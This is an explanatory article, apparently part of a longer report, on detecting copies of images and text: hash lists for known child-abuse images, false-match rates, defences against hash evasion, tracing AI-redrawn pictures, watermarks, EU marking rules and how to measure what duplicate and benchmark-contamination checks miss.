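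The winner of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge, a contest in finding altered copies, has the highest score in the table, but a company may not be free to use it because its developers trained it on a dataset whose licence forbids commercial use. DINOv2-B was the best method without such a restriction. On images from the dataset it had trained on, the winner scored 0.917 in average precision, a measure of ranking with a maximum of 1, against 0.460 for DINOv2-B. Its lead was much smaller on the product photographs, where the scores were 0.815 and 0.703. Published results on the contest's own data can therefore overstate how well specialised detectors will work elsewhere.

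### Copies hidden among the "unrelated" images

The product catalogue contained many near-copies, such as the same artwork on cases for different phones. Before setting the thresholds, Kazempourradi and colleagues removed 6,015 catalogue images and 486 of the 2,000 unregistered photographs because they were copies or close variants of others.

Cleaning up the near-copies made more difference than the choice of method. Without the clean-up, the share of altered copies found fell from 49.5% to 21.4% for PDQ and from 75.5% to 21.2% for the contest winner. The near-copies then counted as unrelated images, so the thresholds had to be strict enough to reject them, which also rejected many of the altered copies.

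If the sample of supposedly harmless images used to set the match threshold for a known-content list contains a few unrecognised copies of listed images, each copy will look like a false match and make the threshold too strict.

Whether a match is false also depends on the purpose of the check. The researchers treated recoloured versions of a registered photograph as separate cases because a registry of origins might need to tell them apart. In 216 comparisons, four for each of 54 such versions, the copy detector SSCD matched the version to the registered photograph 139 times, and PDQ did so 31 times. In a check against a list of illegal images, those matches would be correct and the misses would be errors.

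### How false matches grow with the list

Every entry on a list is another chance for a false match. If a list has $N$ entries and a random pair of unrelated images matches with probability $p$, the expected number of false matches for each image checked is

$$E=Np$$

At the study's false-match rate of one in ten million, a list of ten million entries gives an average of one false match per image. Some pictures, such as simple shapes on plain backgrounds, may match many entries while most match none. But the chance that an image gets at least one false match can't exceed $Np$, the expected number of false matches, so a small enough $Np$ guarantees that this chance is small.

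| Entries on the list | Expected false matches per image at one in ten million | Rate per pair that keeps false alarms to 1% of images |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 10 million |
| 3 million | 0.3 | 1 in 300 million |
| 10 million | 1 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 16.2 million | 1.6 | 1 in 1.6 billion |

The second row is about the size of the Internet Watch Foundation's list, and the last is the total number of hashes LAION received from the two child-protection organisations.

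Even a 1% false-alarm rate is far too high for training data, because it would wrongly flag 10 million images in a collection of one billion. If Amazon used a list of 3 million entries, its false-match rate of about 0.05% would come to about two false matches per ten billion pairs. That is less than a five-hundredth of the rate in the study, even though Amazon used an over-inclusive threshold. The comparison is rough because Amazon's list may have been larger or smaller and the two sets of images were very different.

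The study's detection rates therefore don't directly estimate what a large list would catch. A stricter threshold misses more altered copies. When Kazempourradi and colleagues lowered the permitted rate of false matches from one in ten million to one in a hundred million, the share of altered copies that DINOv2-S found fell from 61.2% to 57.1%. They had too few comparisons to set a reliable threshold for any lower rate.

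Some short codes produce too many false matches even at the strictest threshold. With the 64-bit pHash, more than one in a hundred million pairs of an unregistered and a registered image had identical codes. No threshold can separate such pairs, so a large list needs a longer code or a second check.

A second check doesn't always help much. The researchers compared local details of each image with its closest match in the registry and required at least 12 of them to line up. This cut PDQ's false matches from 267 to 134 and lowered the share of copies found from 49.5% to 48.1%. But when they adjusted the two-step method to allow no more false matches on the calibration images than the threshold alone, it found no more copies than the threshold did. Many of the remaining false matches were near-copies from the catalogue, which had the same local details. The check also needs the original image,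 which a company using a list of illegal images doesn't have.

### Strengthening a hash against deliberate changes

Published attacks have evaded perceptual hashes that companies already use. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, describe a defence called DualShield, which works with existing hashes computed by neural networks. It has two parts:

- **Hardening.** Before publishing an image, its owner makes small changes to the pixels so that later copies are more likely to stay within the matching threshold.
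- **Smoothing.** When someone uploads an image, the platform adds random noise to both the upload and the reference image, compares their hashes, repeats this many times and takes the majority result.

The researchers tested eight hashes on 300 image pairs per attack setting. The average success rate of attackers with full knowledge of the system fell from 98.6% to 11.8%. For attackers who could only submit images and see the system's similarity scores, it fell from 20.6% to 1.3%.

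The averages include a hash that matched every pair of unrelated images in the test, so it would be useless for screening. Leaving it out raises the success rate with DualShield to 13.5% for attackers with full knowledge and 1.5% for other attackers. The averages also cover attacks of three strengths. At the greatest strength, attackers with full knowledge succeeded 30.8% of the time, although changes that large visibly damage the image.

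DualShield made some hashes worse at recognising ordinary copies. For SSCD, the share of copies missed after mild everyday alterations rose from 0.5% to 23.6%. If such alterations are much more common than attacks, a platform using SSCD could miss more copies with the defence than without it.

### What DualShield guarantees

Smoothing also provides a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can turn a match into a non-match. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness. If a match survives the random noise with probability at least $p$, it is safe from any change smaller than

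$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise strength, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a fraction $p$ of a bell curve lies. The tests used $\sigma = 0.1$, so a match that survives 90% of the time is safe up to a change of about 0.13.

The average guarantee was about 0.3 for all eight hashes because the test itself limits it to 0.299. The test used 5,000 noisy comparisons, and even if all of them match, the strongest conclusion at the chosen confidence level is that $p$ is at least 0.9986. More comparisons or stronger noise might produce a larger guarantee, but more comparisons would take more computation and stronger noise would make true matches less reliable.

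The guaranteed limit of 0.3 is tiny. The test images had 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 values. A change of 0.3 spread evenly over them alters each value by about 0.00034, less than a tenth of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If a generator redraws the picture and the values typically change by 10 steps, the total change is about 35, more than 100 times the limit. Sun and colleagues point out that the guarantee also doesn't cover cropping or rotation.

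DualShield is also a poor fit for images already on a list, because nobody can harden an image before publication if it has been circulating for years. The remaining part of the defence, smoothing, reduced the success rate by itself only to 43.8% for attackers with full knowledge and 18.0% for the others. Smoothing also requires adding noise to the reference image, but a list gives companies only hashes. An organisation that keeps a list could compute hashes of many noisy versions in advance, but this would make the list much larger. DualShield is better suited to a photographer or news agency that registers its own pictures before releasing them.

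### The case for keeping the lists

Known-content lists are useful despite the weaknesses of perceptual hashes, because many copies circulate unchanged. The Canadian list matched 1,129 links in LAION-5B by exact hash alone. About 1,000 of the links removed from the dataset were still live in December 2023, more than a year after LAION had assembled it. Child-protection organisations already knew of these images, so a simple check could have kept them out of a training set.

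These checks are also cheap. PDQ takes about 31 milliseconds per image on one processor thread, so a billion images would take roughly 8,600 hours of processing. At the cloud prices Kazempourradi and colleagues quote, that would cost about $400, excluding file downloads. Three million PDQ codes take up 96 megabytes. The same number of DINOv2-B embeddings would take up about 9 gigabytes, which a company could still manage but which is less convenient to distribute.

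Exact hashes produce practically no false matches, and perceptual hashes can produce few if the threshold is strict enough for the size of the list. Neither kind requires anyone at the company to look at illegal images during the search. Hash lists also catch known images that got through the content-based filters LAION used when it built LAION-5B. LAION now recommends that anyone who collects images from the web obtain hash lists from expert organisations.

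A company can use a loose threshold for removing images from training data, where a wrong flag does little harm. Reports need a stricter threshold or a human reviewer because investigators have to deal with each false match, though the company must also consider its legal duties to report. Each report should also state which list and kind of hash produced the match and, where possible, where the company found the image. The Star quotes an NCMEC official who called Amazon's reports "inactionable" because they lacked such details.

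## Tracing generated image variants and catching unlisted content

A list of known content can miss two kinds of AI-generated image. Redrawn versions of listed pictures may differ too much from the originals to match, so a company needs a better way to find the original. Entirely new pictures are not on the list, so the company has to rely on what they show or on a mark added at the source.

### Searching for the original of a redrawn picture

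Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. To redraw an existing picture, the model adds noise to it and then removes the noise, guided by a written prompt.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Origin Identification for Text-Guided Image-to-Image Diffusion Models*, treat tracing as a search in which a system must find a redrawn picture's original among a million others. They built a dataset for this, OriPID, whose training part has 100,000 originals. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 20 prompts for each original, and the generator Stable Diffusion 2 used these to produce two million redrawn pictures.

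The test used 5,000 other originals, each with one prompt, and seven generators. One was Stable Diffusion 2. The other six, Stable Diffusion XL, OpenDalle, ColorfulXL, Kandinsky-3, Stable Diffusion 3 and Kolors, had produced none of the training pictures. Results on these six matter most because a company can't know in advance which generator someone will use.

The measure is mean average precision (mAP). Each redrawn picture has one original, so a search scores 1 divided by the position of that original in the results. The mAP is the average over all $Q$ searches, where $r_i$ is the original's position in search $i$:

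$$\text{mAP}=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

If the originals of three pictures come first, second and tenth, the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the mAP is 53%.

Existing models did very badly. The best of the 19 that Wang and colleagues tested, a copy detector called AnyPattern, reached 29.1%, and SSCD reached 14.8%. DINOv2 ranked the original first for only 2.9% of the redrawn pictures. In the registry test by Kazempourradi and colleagues, DINOv2-B ranked the original first for 87.2% of altered product photographs. That registry was about a tenth of the size and held different photographs, but these differences probably don't explain most of the drop. A detector that works well on crops and overlays can fail on nearly all redrawn pictures.

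### Why training on one generator's pictures isn't enough

The obvious remedy is to train a network on pairs of originals and redrawn pictures, so that it learns to give both similar embeddings. This works for the generator that made the training pictures and much less well for others. All the trained methods in this table learned from Stable Diffusion 2's pictures only:

| Method | mAP, Stable Diffusion 2 | mAP, average of the six others |
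|---|---|---|
| Similarity network, best on Stable Diffusion 2 | 87.1% | 52.2% |
| Similarity network, best on the others | 82.7% | 55.0% |
| Best network designed to generalise | 78.8% | 75.8% |
| Autoencoder embeddings, untrained | 51.0% | 46.9% |
| Autoencoder embeddings with a linear map | 88.8% | 86.6% |

On ColorfulXL's pictures alone, the network in the first row fell to 30.5%, probably because each generator has a recognisable style. A small classifier could identify which of the seven generators had made a picture with 95.9% accuracy. A network trained on one generator's pictures can learn how that generator tends to change an image, which is little help with another generator's pictures.

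The last row shows Wang and colleagues' own method. It beats the better of the ordinary similarity networks by 31.6 points and the best network designed to generalise by 10.8 points, which is still a substantial lead.

That network is also far slower, because it compares detailed maps of two pictures instead of two lists of numbers. At the reported speeds, the network would need about 4.4 years of processing to compare a billion images with a list of three million. The linear method would need about 44 hours, plus another 44 to compute the embeddings.

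### How the linear map works

The generators in this test work on compressed lists of numbers rather than directly on pixels. Each has an autoencoder, whose encoder turns a picture into such a list and whose decoder turns the list back into a picture. Stable Diffusion 2's encoder reduces a 256-by-256-pixel picture to 4,096 numbers.

Wang and colleagues run every picture, redrawn or original, through this one encoder and multiply the resulting list by a matrix $\mathbf{W}$. Training adjusts only the matrix, so that a redrawn picture lands close to its original and far from other pictures.

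They also give a theoretical argument for why this should work. Let $\mathcal{E}(o)$ be the embedding of the original and $\mathcal{E}(g)$ that of the redrawn picture. Then

$$\mathcal{E}(g)-\mathcal{E}(o)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\,\left(\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise added to the original and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the generator's estimate of that noise. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when there is more noise. A well-trained generator estimates the noise accurately, so the two embeddings should differ little, and a suitable matrix can shrink the remaining difference. The square root grows with the amount of noise, so the argument is weaker when the generator redraws the picture more freely.

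Wang and colleagues call the method theoretically guaranteed, which seems too strong. Their proof assumes that the difference between the embeddings is already close to zero. If it were, almost any matrix would keep them close, and the plain embeddings should already work well, but they score about 50%. The part of the proof about other generators also relies on an observed similarity between matrices trained on different generators' pictures.

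The experiments are better evidence. The generators use different encoders, so a shared encoder does not explain why the method carries over. Embeddings from Stable Diffusion 2 and Kandinsky-3 have an average cosine similarity close to zero. Replacing the encoder with one from either of two video generators barely changed the result. A more flexible nonlinear network overfit when used in place of the matrix, which suggests that the matrix generalises partly because it is too simple to learn one generator's style.

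The method also worked nearly as well on degraded pictures. The heaviest blur in the tests lowered the mAP on the six other generators by 3.7 points, and the heaviest compression lowered it by 0.3 points.

### From a search to a screening tool

Every picture in the test had an original among the references, so the test didn't measure whether the method could recognize a picture that had none. A good mAP therefore doesn't show that the method could screen images against a list. A method can rank well but screen poorly, as OpenCLIP did in the registry test, where it usually ranked the right photograph first but missed most copies at a strict threshold. The linear map may do better, but checking would require running it on redrawn pictures with no original in the collection.

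The results also cover only one way of redrawing, in which a generator adds noise to a picture and then removes it, guided by a prompt. Wang and colleagues' theorems do not cover editors that follow written instructions or use a picture as an extra prompt, which work differently. All seven generators date from 2024 or earlier. The test pictures show subjects such as landscapes, buildings and animals, so an organisation with lawful access to listed images would need to check the error rates on those images.

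Sharing the embeddings with companies, as organisations now share hashes, would also be a problem, because an autoencoder's embedding is a compressed picture that the matching decoder can restore. Applying the matrix doesn't prevent this if the multiplication can be reversed. A smaller matrix that discards some information would be safer, and Wang and colleagues found that the matrix can be fairly small without much loss, but the resulting embeddings should still be tested before anyone shares them.

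The organisation that holds the list could instead run the search itself, but companies would then have to send it embeddings of their own images, which raises the same privacy problem in the other direction. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of encryption that lets servers compare hashes without decrypting them, so that several parties must cooperate to read even the result. The method is designed for 96-bit hashes, and embeddings of thousands of numbers would need much more computing.

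### Judging an image by what it shows

Tracing can't help with a picture that has no original. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that the charity's analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as showing realistic child sexual abuse. The figure includes only material that reached the analysts, not all that exists. Such material was still a relatively small share of what the charity dealt with.

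A list can catch later copies of such an image, but someone has to recognise it the first time. To do this, companies use content classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples to score how likely an image is to belong to a category.

Rare categories make the false alarms hard to manage. Let $\pi$ be the share of images that belong to the category, $d$ the share of those that the classifier detects, and $f$ the share of other images that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is

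$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose a billion images include 10,000 that belong to the category, and the classifier detects 94% of them. These invented false-alarm rates lead to very different amounts of work:

| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,400 | 10 million | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,400 | 100,000 | 8.6% |
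| 1 in a million | 9,400 | 1,000 | 90% |

At ten seconds per image, a person would need about 27,800 hours to review the flags in the first row and about 300 hours for the second. A developer who only wants to clean a training set could skip the review and delete all ten million images flagged in the first row, which make up 1% of the data. But someone has to check an image before reporting it or punishing a user, because a classifier can mistake a medical photograph or a family picture for abuse. The law in many countries restricts who may view suspected abuse images, so a company may have to pass them to an authorised organisation, as the researchers who searched LAION-5B did.

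Human review has limits too. The Internet Watch Foundation says the AI-generated material it sees is often indistinguishable from photographs. Its experts recognise some of it as synthetic only because they know the victims and know that the event shown never happened. A reviewer may therefore be sure what an image shows but not whether it is a photograph. This doesn't matter for excluding the image from training data, but investigators need to know whether a real child is in danger.

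### What filtering a whole category achieves

Some people have proposed removing all pictures of children from training data, including ordinary ones, so that a model can't learn to depict them. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) describes a study led by Ana-Maria Cretu that tested more than 20 automated methods for finding these pictures. The methods detected about 94% of them.

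Although that rate is high for a classifier, it is too low for a filter that has to remove every image of a child. If 5% of a billion training images showed children, 3 million of those would remain after filtering. The study concludes that filtering training data offers only limited protection.

The case for known-content lists remains as strong, but neither a list nor a filter can guarantee that a finished model is unable to produce particular content.

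### Telling AI images from photographs

Other classifiers try to tell whether AI made an image, whatever it shows. Singhi and colleagues point out two weaknesses in many existing ones. Detectors trained on one generator's images do poorly on images from other generators, much as similarity networks do with redrawn pictures. Resizing and compression also destroy the traces these detectors look for.

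Newer detectors built on general image models such as CLIP are more accurate and hold up better. Singhi and colleagues report that their own detector improves on rivals by 25%, but it is part of a system they promote. Even a perfect detector of this kind would not show whether an image is illegal or which original it came from.

### Signed records of where an image came from

Cameras, editing programs and generators that support the C2PA technical standard can attach a signed record of a file's origin and edits, which a classifier could only estimate. The signature shows who made the record and that nobody has altered the file since. A generator that redraws pictures could also record which image it started from, so nobody would need to search for the original.

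The C2PA record attached to an image is easy to lose. Its signature depends on the file's exact bytes, as a cryptographic hash does, so resizing or recompressing the image invalidates it. Kazempourradi and colleagues note that taking a screenshot or uploading the image to a platform can also remove the record. The standard also allows soft bindings, which let someone who has only the image look up the lost record in a registry. Singhi and colleagues conclude that C2PA doesn't work in practice, which is fair only as a criticism of the attached record.

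A soft binding can be a watermark that carries an identifier. It can also be a fingerprint, a perceptual hash or embedding that the registry compares with its entries. Fingerprints work for pictures that already exist if someone registers them, while watermarks work only for copies made after someone added the mark.

Signed records and watermarks don't help with a picture whose maker didn't add them, and a missing record or watermark is no evidence that an image is a photograph. A valid signature doesn't prove that the record is true, so its value depends on how much one trusts the signer.

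### Watermarks that appear in unmarked images

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested image watermarks on 85 pictures. The watermarks generally survived compression, resizing, blur and brightness changes, but some disappeared when the picture was cropped. At the cloud prices in the study, marking a billion one-megapixel images with PixelSeal, the best all-round method, would cost about $2,600.

The detectors for TrustMark, a family of four related watermarks, sometimes report a mark in pictures that have none. They report a mark whenever they can correct the bits they read into a valid code, and even random bits are sometimes close enough to a valid code to be corrected. The researchers ran each detector on every unmarked picture and on three lightly altered versions of it. Depending on the TrustMark variant, the detector reported a mark at least once for 5.9% to 15.3% of the pictures.

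The fix is to check for a particular code. If an unmarked image produces random bits, each bit has an even chance of matching the expected code. TrustMark hides 100 bits, and the probability that at least 74 match by chance is about one in 1.2 million. None of the 85 unmarked pictures had that many matches, but a sample that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 4%. The much lower figure therefore depends on the bits being random, which is consistent with the researchers' data.

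When each image was read once, the TrustMark detectors wrongly flagged 2.1% to 4.4% of unmarked images. In a training set with a billion unmarked images, that would mean 21 to 44 million false alarms, while checking for one expected code would produce about 830.

This check suits a company that puts the same code in everything its generator makes and only wants to know whether an image is its own. It suits a registry less well if every image has its own code, because each code adds another chance of a false match, as each entry on a known-content list does. The registry also needs to read the code accurately enough to identify the matching entry. After ordinary compression, all the pictures marked with PixelSeal at a low strength passed the check for their expected code, but the decoder read all 256 bits correctly in only 31.8% of them. A stronger mark helps but lowers image quality somewhat,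 and error correction helps but somewhat reduces capacity.

The same file can also give different watermark bits on different computers. Kazempourradi and colleagues traced this to the way two types of processor converted colours. Anyone who relies on a watermark as evidence should therefore record the hardware and software used to read it.

### Using watermarks and fingerprints together

Watermarks and fingerprints tend to fail on different copies, so a registry can identify more copies by using both. Kazempourradi and colleagues marked registered photographs with TrustMark, altered the marked copies, and recorded whether the watermark or a fingerprint still identified each one. For 69% of the altered copies, at least one of the two did.

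Neither check identified the remaining 31%. The combined rate is also only slightly better than the 65.0% that DINOv2-B found on its own in the main registry test. The copies in that test carried no watermark, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a registry with a good fingerprint may gain less from adding a watermark than one would expect from two independent checks.

The 69% figure applies to edits such as crops, overlays and recompression. It is probably lower for redrawn pictures, because existing fingerprints do badly on them and earlier research showed that regenerating an image can remove a mark hidden in its pixels.

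Adding a watermark can also change an image's fingerprint enough that it no longer matches the original. This happened to 62.0% of the marked images when they were compared by ISCC code, a perceptual hash that is an international standard. A registry that uses both watermarks and fingerprints should therefore compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark, or store a fingerprint for each version.

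### The marking duty in the European Union

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible.

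The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment that the European Union adopted that summer gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, so the duty now applies to both old and new systems.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. The Commission published the code in June 2026. It then adopted guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin.

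Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't prescribe a marking technique or set a minimum performance. Two providers could both mark their images, even if one uses a watermark that survives most everyday edits and the other uses one that many edits remove. A platform that wants to rely on the marks needs to know what share survive the edits its users make, and how often the detector wrongly flags unmarked images under the detection rule the platform will use.

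Reliable marks would make it easier to exclude synthetic images from a training set or limit their number. They wouldn't show that an image is a variant of a listed one, because an "AI-generated" label doesn't identify the original. The duty also falls on providers, so it can't ensure that a mark is still there when a web crawler collects the image.

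## Measuring how many copies a check misses

A company can count the items its duplicate check flags, but it has no record of the copies the check misses. To estimate how many it misses, the company has to run the check on known copies. It also has to measure false matches, because a check could catch every copy simply by flagging every item.

### Planting known copies

The test should use harmless public material, such as openly licensed photographs or published benchmark questions. The tester makes variants of each original, mixes them into the data the check will search, and removes them afterwards so that no model trains on them.

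Using the real data tests the whole pipeline, not just its last step. *What Should We Remove?* reports that a policy using an LLM judge found 98% of the contaminated pairs in its test data, but this figure covers only pairs that a search that uses less compute had already retrieved. If that search had retrieved half of all contaminated pairs, the pipeline would have found about 49% of the total.

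The variants should include every kind likely to appear in the data being checked, such as recompressed images, translations and the output of the developer's own rewriting model. Each kind should have its own miss rate, because an average depends on how many variants of each kind are in the test. The unrelated items should also be hard to distinguish from copies, such as different questions on the same topic.

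A generated rewording can change the answer to a question, in which case it is no longer a copy. Shihab and colleagues accepted a paraphrase only if it kept the answer, shared a limited number of words with the original, and passed two models that judge whether one text implies another. They got an acceptable paraphrase for 138 of 200 questions. A filter like this removes bad test items, but it may also remove the rewordings that are hardest to recognise, which would make a duplicate check look better than it is.

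### Having people verify the labels

Unverified labels can be badly wrong. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) reports that two investigators examined 406 pairs of programs that a dataset listed as doing the same thing and concluded that 379 (93%) did not. A good check tested on such a dataset would appear to miss most of the "copies".

For *What Should We Remove?*, two reviewers labelled 594 pairs without seeing the similarity scores or each other's labels. They agreed on 89.4% of the pairs, and a further review settled the rest.

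Even experts are unsure whether some pairs are duplicates. *Epstein Files Engine* (2026) describes a document search tool and compares its duplicate check with human labels on files held by The New York Times. The check's recall was 0.86, but the reviewers were unsure about 18% of the sampled population, and resolving those cases differently could lower recall to 0.59. Testers should therefore report how they counted doubtful pairs.

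### Separating tuning from measurement

A threshold chosen to suit one set of pairs will usually do better on that set than on new data. The tester should therefore divide the originals into a tuning set and a test set, keep all variants of an original in the same set as the original, and use the test set only after settling on a threshold. Kazempourradi and colleagues split their unregistered photographs this way.

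*FineVision* (2025), an open collection of images and text for training models, uses a cosine threshold of 0.95, chosen by looking at examples. Charts that shared a template but had different numbers scored just above the threshold, and some duplicate hand drawings scored just below it. Such examples show what kinds of error occur but not how often.

*What Should We Remove?* describes a stricter procedure. Before anyone labelled a pair, the study fixed five candidate thresholds and a rule for choosing between them. The rule was to take the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of flags in the tuning set were correct, counting doubtful pairs as errors. None of the five qualified, and at the best one 21% of flags were correct.

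The results also varied greatly between datasets. At a threshold of 0.95, 21% of flags were correct in the tuning set and 82% in the test set, which used different benchmark questions and training collections. Even a carefully measured threshold may perform differently on new data, so developers should repeat the measurement when the data changes.

### Counting each original once

Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that altered copies of one picture tend to succeed or fail together. Ten variants of one original therefore provide less evidence than single variants of ten originals. If a test has $n$ originals with $m$ variants each, and the results for two variants of the same original have a correlation of $r$, the number of independent trials is effectively

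$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)r}$$

With 100 originals, ten variants of each, and a correlation of 0.5 between results for variants of the same original, the 1,000 results provide about as much information as 182 independent ones. The simplest remedy is to calculate the share of variants missed for each original, average those shares, and base the margin of error on the number of originals.

Even a large test may be built from few original questions. NVIDIA's test used more than 10,000 altered questions, but altering about 200 originals in 52 ways each would produce that many.

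### Why retrieval comes before judging

A judge's flags can be mostly right or almost all wrong, depending on how common duplicates are among the pairs it checks. Suppose a judge finds 80% of duplicates and wrongly flags 5.5% of other pairs. The table shows its results on a million pairs when 40% are duplicates and when 4 in 10,000 are, the two shares Spiesberger and colleagues estimated for MBPP exercises.

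| | Closest matches | All texts |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates among the million pairs | 400,000 | 400 |
| Duplicates flagged | 320,000 | 320 |
| Other pairs wrongly flagged | 33,000 | 54,978 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 91% | 0.6% |

Retrieval makes the judge useful by removing most of the unrelated pairs first.

The smaller model that Spiesberger and colleagues trained to recognise MBPP duplicates has the same problem. On a test set in which a quarter of the pairs were duplicates, it wrongly flagged 3 of the 420 non-duplicate pairs, so nearly 98% of its flags were correct. If the error rates stayed the same but only 4 in 10,000 pairs were duplicates, about 5% of its flags would be correct. The model could work well on retrieved candidates but would be a poor filter for a whole corpus.

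### Looking for misses among unflagged pairs

Planted copies may differ from real ones, so it is also worth having people label a sample of the pairs that the check did not flag. The share of duplicates in that sample can be far from the miss rate, which is the share of all duplicate pairs that the check did not flag.

In the New York Times files, the check missed an estimated 14% of duplicates, with a margin of error from zero to 31%. Only 1.4% of the unflagged pairs were duplicates, but duplicates were rare to begin with.

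The share of duplicates a check misses depends partly on how many pairs it leaves unflagged. In *Dataset Collections* (2026), a study of medical image datasets, people labelled 1,000 pairs that a perceptual hash check flagged as duplicates and 4,000 that it didn't. About 99% of the flagged pairs were duplicates, but so were about 24% of the unflagged ones. Suppose those percentages hold for a set of 100,000 pairs. If the check flags 10,000 of them, it finds 9,900 duplicates and misses 21,600, a miss rate of 69%. If it flags 90,000, it finds 89,100 and misses 2,400, a miss rate of 2.6%. We can't tell from the labelled sample alone which case is closer to the truth.

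The result also depends on how the tester picks unflagged pairs. *CleanPatrick* (2025) describes an image dataset whose near-duplicate labels came from an embedding search followed by human review. To look for copies the search had missed, three experts labelled another 450 pairs. They found none among the 300 pairs chosen by a perceptual hash and a measure of structural similarity, but at least 17 among the other 150. Checking only those 300 pairs would have made it seem that the search missed almost no copies.

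### What a perfect score can show

Suppose a check catches all of 300 known copies, each made from a different original. If its true miss rate were $q$, the probability of this result would be

$$(1-q)^{300}$$

A check that misses 1% of copies has about a 4.9% chance of a perfect score in 300 independent trials. A perfect score therefore shows only that the miss rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. With $n$ trials and no misses, the upper limit is about $3/n$, so showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 originals with no misses.

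The two-sided intervals common in research papers are slightly wider, allowing a miss rate of up to about $3.7/n$. *Identity-Duplication Auditing in National-Scale Neuroimaging Repositories* (2026) tested a duplicate check for brain scans on 54 pairs already known from genetic data. The check found all 54, and the 95% interval for its recall was 93.4% to 100%, so it could still miss up to 6.6% of such pairs. Genetic data was a good choice because it identified the pairs independently of how the scans looked.

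### When someone can choose the variant

A low miss rate doesn't protect against a person who can keep trying. Suppose a check catches each variant with 99% probability, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of 100 variants passes is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

Attempts to evade a check with different variants of the same original are rarely independent. If the check catches almost every variant of some originals and very few variants of others, it may catch all 100 variants of an original from the first group. If every variant of an original gets the same result, making 100 gives no better chance of evading the check than making one.

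A person who learns from each attempt can get copies past a check more often than independent trials would suggest. They can also choose the kind of variant the check misses most. An average catch rate of 99% over ten kinds could mean that the check catches every variant of nine kinds but only 90% of the tenth, so a person who uses only the tenth kind has a 10% chance of passing each time. Testing randomly chosen variants, however many, can't set an upper limit on that person's success rate, because the person isn't choosing at random.

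A platform that screens uploads can reduce the chance that a copy gets through by limiting attempts. If the check has a 1% miss rate, someone who makes five independent attempts has about a 4.9% chance of getting at least one copy through. The limit has to apply to people rather than accounts, or someone can avoid it by opening more accounts. It also doesn't help against a person who can run the same check privately.

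If a platform keeps its threshold and similarity scores secret, someone trying to evade the check learns less from private testing and from each attempt. In tests of the image defence DualShield, attackers who could only submit images and see scores succeeded far less often than those with full knowledge of the system. But a platform shouldn't rely on secrecy alone, because the threshold can leak and even an acceptance or rejection reveals something about it.

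A developer who wants to get benchmark questions past its own decontamination check faces none of these limits, because it knows the threshold and can run the check as often as it likes. An outside auditor should therefore choose the test variants and keep them from the developer until the check's settings are final.

### What a credible report states

A credible report on a duplicate check states what data the developer searched, what counts as a duplicate, and which method and threshold the check used. It also gives the rates of missed copies and false matches, the kinds of variant tested, the number of duplicates found and who checked the results. A platform that needs to keep its threshold secret can give it to an auditor and still publish the error rates.

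This table compares three published accounts from 2026 with that list. Two cover searches for benchmark questions, and the third covers Amazon's search for known child sexual abuse images.

| | *K2-Horizon* | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data searched | All training data | Fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data | Billions of public web items |
| What counts as a duplicate | Enough shared wording | Four kinds of contamination, from direct copy to shared method | A match with known abuse material |
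| Method | Runs of 8 tokens | Word overlap and embeddings, then a judge | Automated hash matching |
| Threshold | Overlap score of 0.85 | Similarity cut-offs, then a severity rating of at least 3 | "Over-inclusive", no number |
| Miss rate | None given | 12.5% and 20.9% for the judge on two benchmarks | None given |
| False-match rate | None given | 1 in 12,763 in the test | Only the share of flags that were wrong |
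| Variants tested | None | 13 kinds at four strengths | None mentioned |
| Number found | 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents | 20,671 training examples | 1,098,047 flags, 4,376 confirmed |
| Who checked | The team reviewed results by benchmark and dataset | A language model | Human reviewers |

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* comes closest to the full list. Its main weakness is that its description of the search mentions no human review of the pairs flagged in real data. The judge flagged about 3% of the real candidate pairs as severe contamination. If it wrongly flagged even 1% of the candidates, about a third of those flags would be mistakes. Its false-match rate was much lower in the test, but that rate may not carry over because the candidates in real data are the closest matches from a far larger collection. Having people label a few hundred of the flagged pairs would show what share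 are mistakes.

The K2 team gives no error rates but says that its method won't find paraphrases or translations. *QVAC Genesis III* describes a search of its synthetic corpus that found 17 contaminated documents, and concludes that all reported benchmark scores are "trustworthy". The researchers inspected 190 other matches by hand and found that all were false, but this doesn't measure how many contaminated documents the search missed. Because the search compared wording, it won't find paraphrases or translations either.

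A report should also state what it counts. The K2 team counts matches and documents, but one benchmark question can appear in thousands of documents. NVIDIA also reports that its matches involved 1,808 benchmark questions, 6.0% of those it searched for, which is more useful for judging a score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which looks for benchmark questions in models' output, likewise counts each question once.

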